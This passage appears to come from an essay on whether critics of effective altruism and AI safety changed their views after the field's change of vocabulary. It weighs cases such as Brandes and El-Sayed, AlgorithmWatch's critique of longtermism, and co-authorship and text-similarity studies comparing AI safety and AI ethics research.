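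Marshall is right that the conclusion doesn't follow, since a warning can be true even if the reasons for it are bad. But the association can reasonably affect how much a layman trusts the warning, because twenty researchers who picked up an idea on the same forum did not reach it independently. Marshall comes closest to having been moved by the critics' accusations, since he connects his doubts with the movement's ideas and social ties. However, the change of name plays no part in his account, and he reports unease, not that he gave up a settled view of AI safety.

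In October The Economist published a leader that Hindustan Times reprinted as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. It complains that some critics who want to speed up AI find it easier "to play the nerd than the ball", and calls their talk of cultish fanatics too crude. It says effective altruists have repeatedly been right about how fast AI would progress, and that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios from their old blog posts.

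On this account, events caused the change of position. People who publish hundreds of frightening predictions will get some right, so whether events justified the change depends on how many of the old scenarios came to nothing. Torres's review lists some failed predictions. Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come in 2021, soon revised this to 2025, expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010, and thought that his own team would build a superintelligence around 2008 or 2010. Scoring the predictions fairly would require a list drawn up before anyone looked at the results. The incidents also bear only on whether AI systems escape human control, and a correct forecast about that is not evidence that trillions of future people should outweigh the living.

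The Economist itself is far from convinced by the philosophy. It objects that nobody can accurately weigh outcomes for billions of people over centuries, that extinction is so bad that even a tiny chance of it overwhelms every other concern, and that people who calculate on behalf of all humanity may stop noticing the rights of the person next door. It also fears that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley trust only themselves with the technology. The leader uses the movement's old name throughout and doesn't address whether "safety" disguises it. It gives no earlier Economist opinion to compare with this one.

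Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, comes closest to having changed position. He told AFP, in the article that Khaleej Times carried, that he was sceptical when AI became a major EA cause and found it "even a little bit off-putting". He then said, "I was totally wrong about it." He now considers the work on AI safety valuable, and believes nobody would take the issue very seriously today without the people who pioneered it. But he doesn't say when he changed his mind or why, and the only evidence of his earlier opinion is his own recollection. AFP met him at EA Global, the movement's conference, where a reporter is more likely to find sceptics who came round than those who left. He had doubted one of the movement's causes, which is a much smaller objection than Torres's or Gebru's.

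Abdul El-Sayed, an epidemiologist and the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, shows that people can meet the standard, although he wasn't a critic of the alleged rebrand. In July 2026 he released a plan for a federal agency to oversee AI, modelled on the one that approves medicines. Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026) reports that on 9 September he said the plan didn't go far enough and backed a pause in development. He named Coxon's resignation as the reason, though he was also running for office in a week when voters were frightened. If language helped to persuade him, it was Coxon's blunt talk of extinction.

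### Critics who engage without agreeing

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the social effects of automated systems, has set out the terms on which it would discuss long-term risk. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) says that future people matter and that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but rejects, on three grounds, the way longtermists reason about them.

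- Technological determinism: people who start from the assumption that AGI will arrive ask how to align it, and stop asking whether anyone should build it and under what constraints.
- False precision: a coin's chance of landing heads rests on repeated trials, while a survey of AI researchers about AGI collects personal opinions. Multiplying those opinions by enormous populations makes them look like measurements.
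- Illusion of neutrality: everyone opposes extinction, so making it the priority looks impartial. But dignity and justice are hard to put into the same sum, and so they drop out of it.

Loi and colleagues also suggest that longtermists neglect dangers with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate, leaving nobody able to deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible as a disaster from misaligned AI. They admit that showing a systematic bias against such dangers would take empirical research.

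In their view, genuine dialogue is impossible while longtermists assign overwhelming value to preventing unlikely extinctions, because "one framework is designed to override the other". A change of method might therefore satisfy them, though a change of vocabulary would not. A safety researcher could stop counting future generations altogether, as Nanda's pitch allows. That would remove only part of the objection, because a 1 percent chance of extinction would outrank nearly every present harm from AI even if only people now alive count. The dispute would then be about whether the 1 percent estimate is right, and whether rights belong in such a sum at all.

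Loi and colleagues state their position and don't report having changed it. They repeat the complaint about congressional fellows as support for their criticism, and don't say that it changed their view of AI safety.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a talk at a conference on language models in Montreal in October 2025 that covered harms from flattering chatbots to possible extinction. He placed the doomers and their critics, including *The AI Con*, on one map, argued that progress against any of these risks helps with the others, and asked his listeners to be willing to change their minds. In CNTR's *Imagining Dystopias* (2025), a researcher from a centre for responsible technology at Brown University called the sentiment nice but declined. "People who have to imagine dystopias are not living in them," the researcher wrote, arguing that the two kinds of research start from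 unequal positions because billionaires fund the work on existential risk while the Trump administration's cuts fall mostly on institutions that study social harms.

This objection is a good reason to redirect grants, but it doesn't address whether the larger danger is real. Carlini couldn't have answered it by choosing different words, though perhaps it could be answered with funding. That same month, ten foundations announced $500 million over five years to give people a stake in the future of AI. For comparison, Loi and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment research at $336 million, which excludes safety spending by companies and other donors.

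### Co-authors and vocabulary

If many critics had changed position, one might expect researchers in AI ethics and AI safety to work together more. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, measured how much they do. (Dani Roytburg is a machine-learning researcher, not the journalist who reported on Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex".) Roytburg and Miller gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by the share of its keywords that belonged to safety, and each author by their papers. An author whose keywords all came from one list counted as "pure", and everyone else as "mixed".

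They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. Of these links, 83.1 percent joined people in the same field, compared with the roughly half expected if 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors had chosen partners at random. They also shuffled the labels and rewired the network at random, and both tests confirmed that chance would not produce such a separation.

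The figure is hard to interpret because 51 percent of the authors in the network were mixed. Under the strict rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together, since the paper's keywords would have counted towards both their scores. Yet about one tie in six crosses between the fields, so the calculation must have assigned at least some mixed authors to one field or the other. Assigning them differently could change the percentage noticeably.

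Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields. But when they shuffled the field labels, the figure was still 52.9 percent. Most of that dependence would therefore exist however one divided the network, so it is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

Roytburg and Miller (2025) acknowledge that they left out journals and preprints, and that co-authorship captures collaboration but not every exchange of ideas. Co-authorship also doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. A fairness researcher who came to fear extinction but kept working with the same colleagues would not change the 83.1 percent figure, and two people who disagree about extinction can still write a paper together on explaining a model's decisions. Because the network combines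 six years of data, it can't show whether the fields drew closer after FTX failed.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, March 2026) follows the fields of AI ethics and AI safety over time. It compares 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences with 1,780 safety papers, most of them from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a program that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. By this measure, the two fields have become more alike because safety papers have come to resemble the average ethics paper. Ethics papers have not moved towards safety in the same way.

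That is the opposite of what one would expect if safety researchers had been converting their critics, but it doesn't show that the critics converted them either. Researchers in both fields now write about chatbots, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that those who use AI tools may also have begun to sound alike. They did find shared problems, such as unreliable benchmarks, opaque models and weak governance, though the two fields often approach these for different reasons. Ethics papers on explanation are typically about whether a person can contest a decision, while safety papers are about what happens inside the model.

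Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of dealing with the divide: trying to discredit the other side, refusing to discuss the disagreement, attending the same conference but talking past one another, or stating differences and cooperating where possible. They recommend the last, which they call "critical bridging", but only for research problems. They set aside the question of whether communities or worldviews can be reconciled, which they say would require anthropological or sociological work. A critic's change of mind about AI safety would fall under that question.

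Measuring whether critics have been persuaded would require asking the same people more than once how likely they think a catastrophe is, which harms should be funded first, and how much they trust those who warn of extinction. An experiment could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the rebranding charge. Half the participants would read a case for regulation that uses the term "existential risk", and the other half would read the same case with "catastrophic risk". Some participants in each half would also learn who funds the field and how its vocabulary changed after FTX. Rethink Priorities has tested such labels on the general public, but few members of the public have published objections that they could retract. Critics who have are few, which limits the sample. With 200 participants in two equal groups, a researcher could expect to detect only a large effect, such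 as a rise in agreement from 20 to 38 percent, and would therefore also need to ask those who changed their views why they did.
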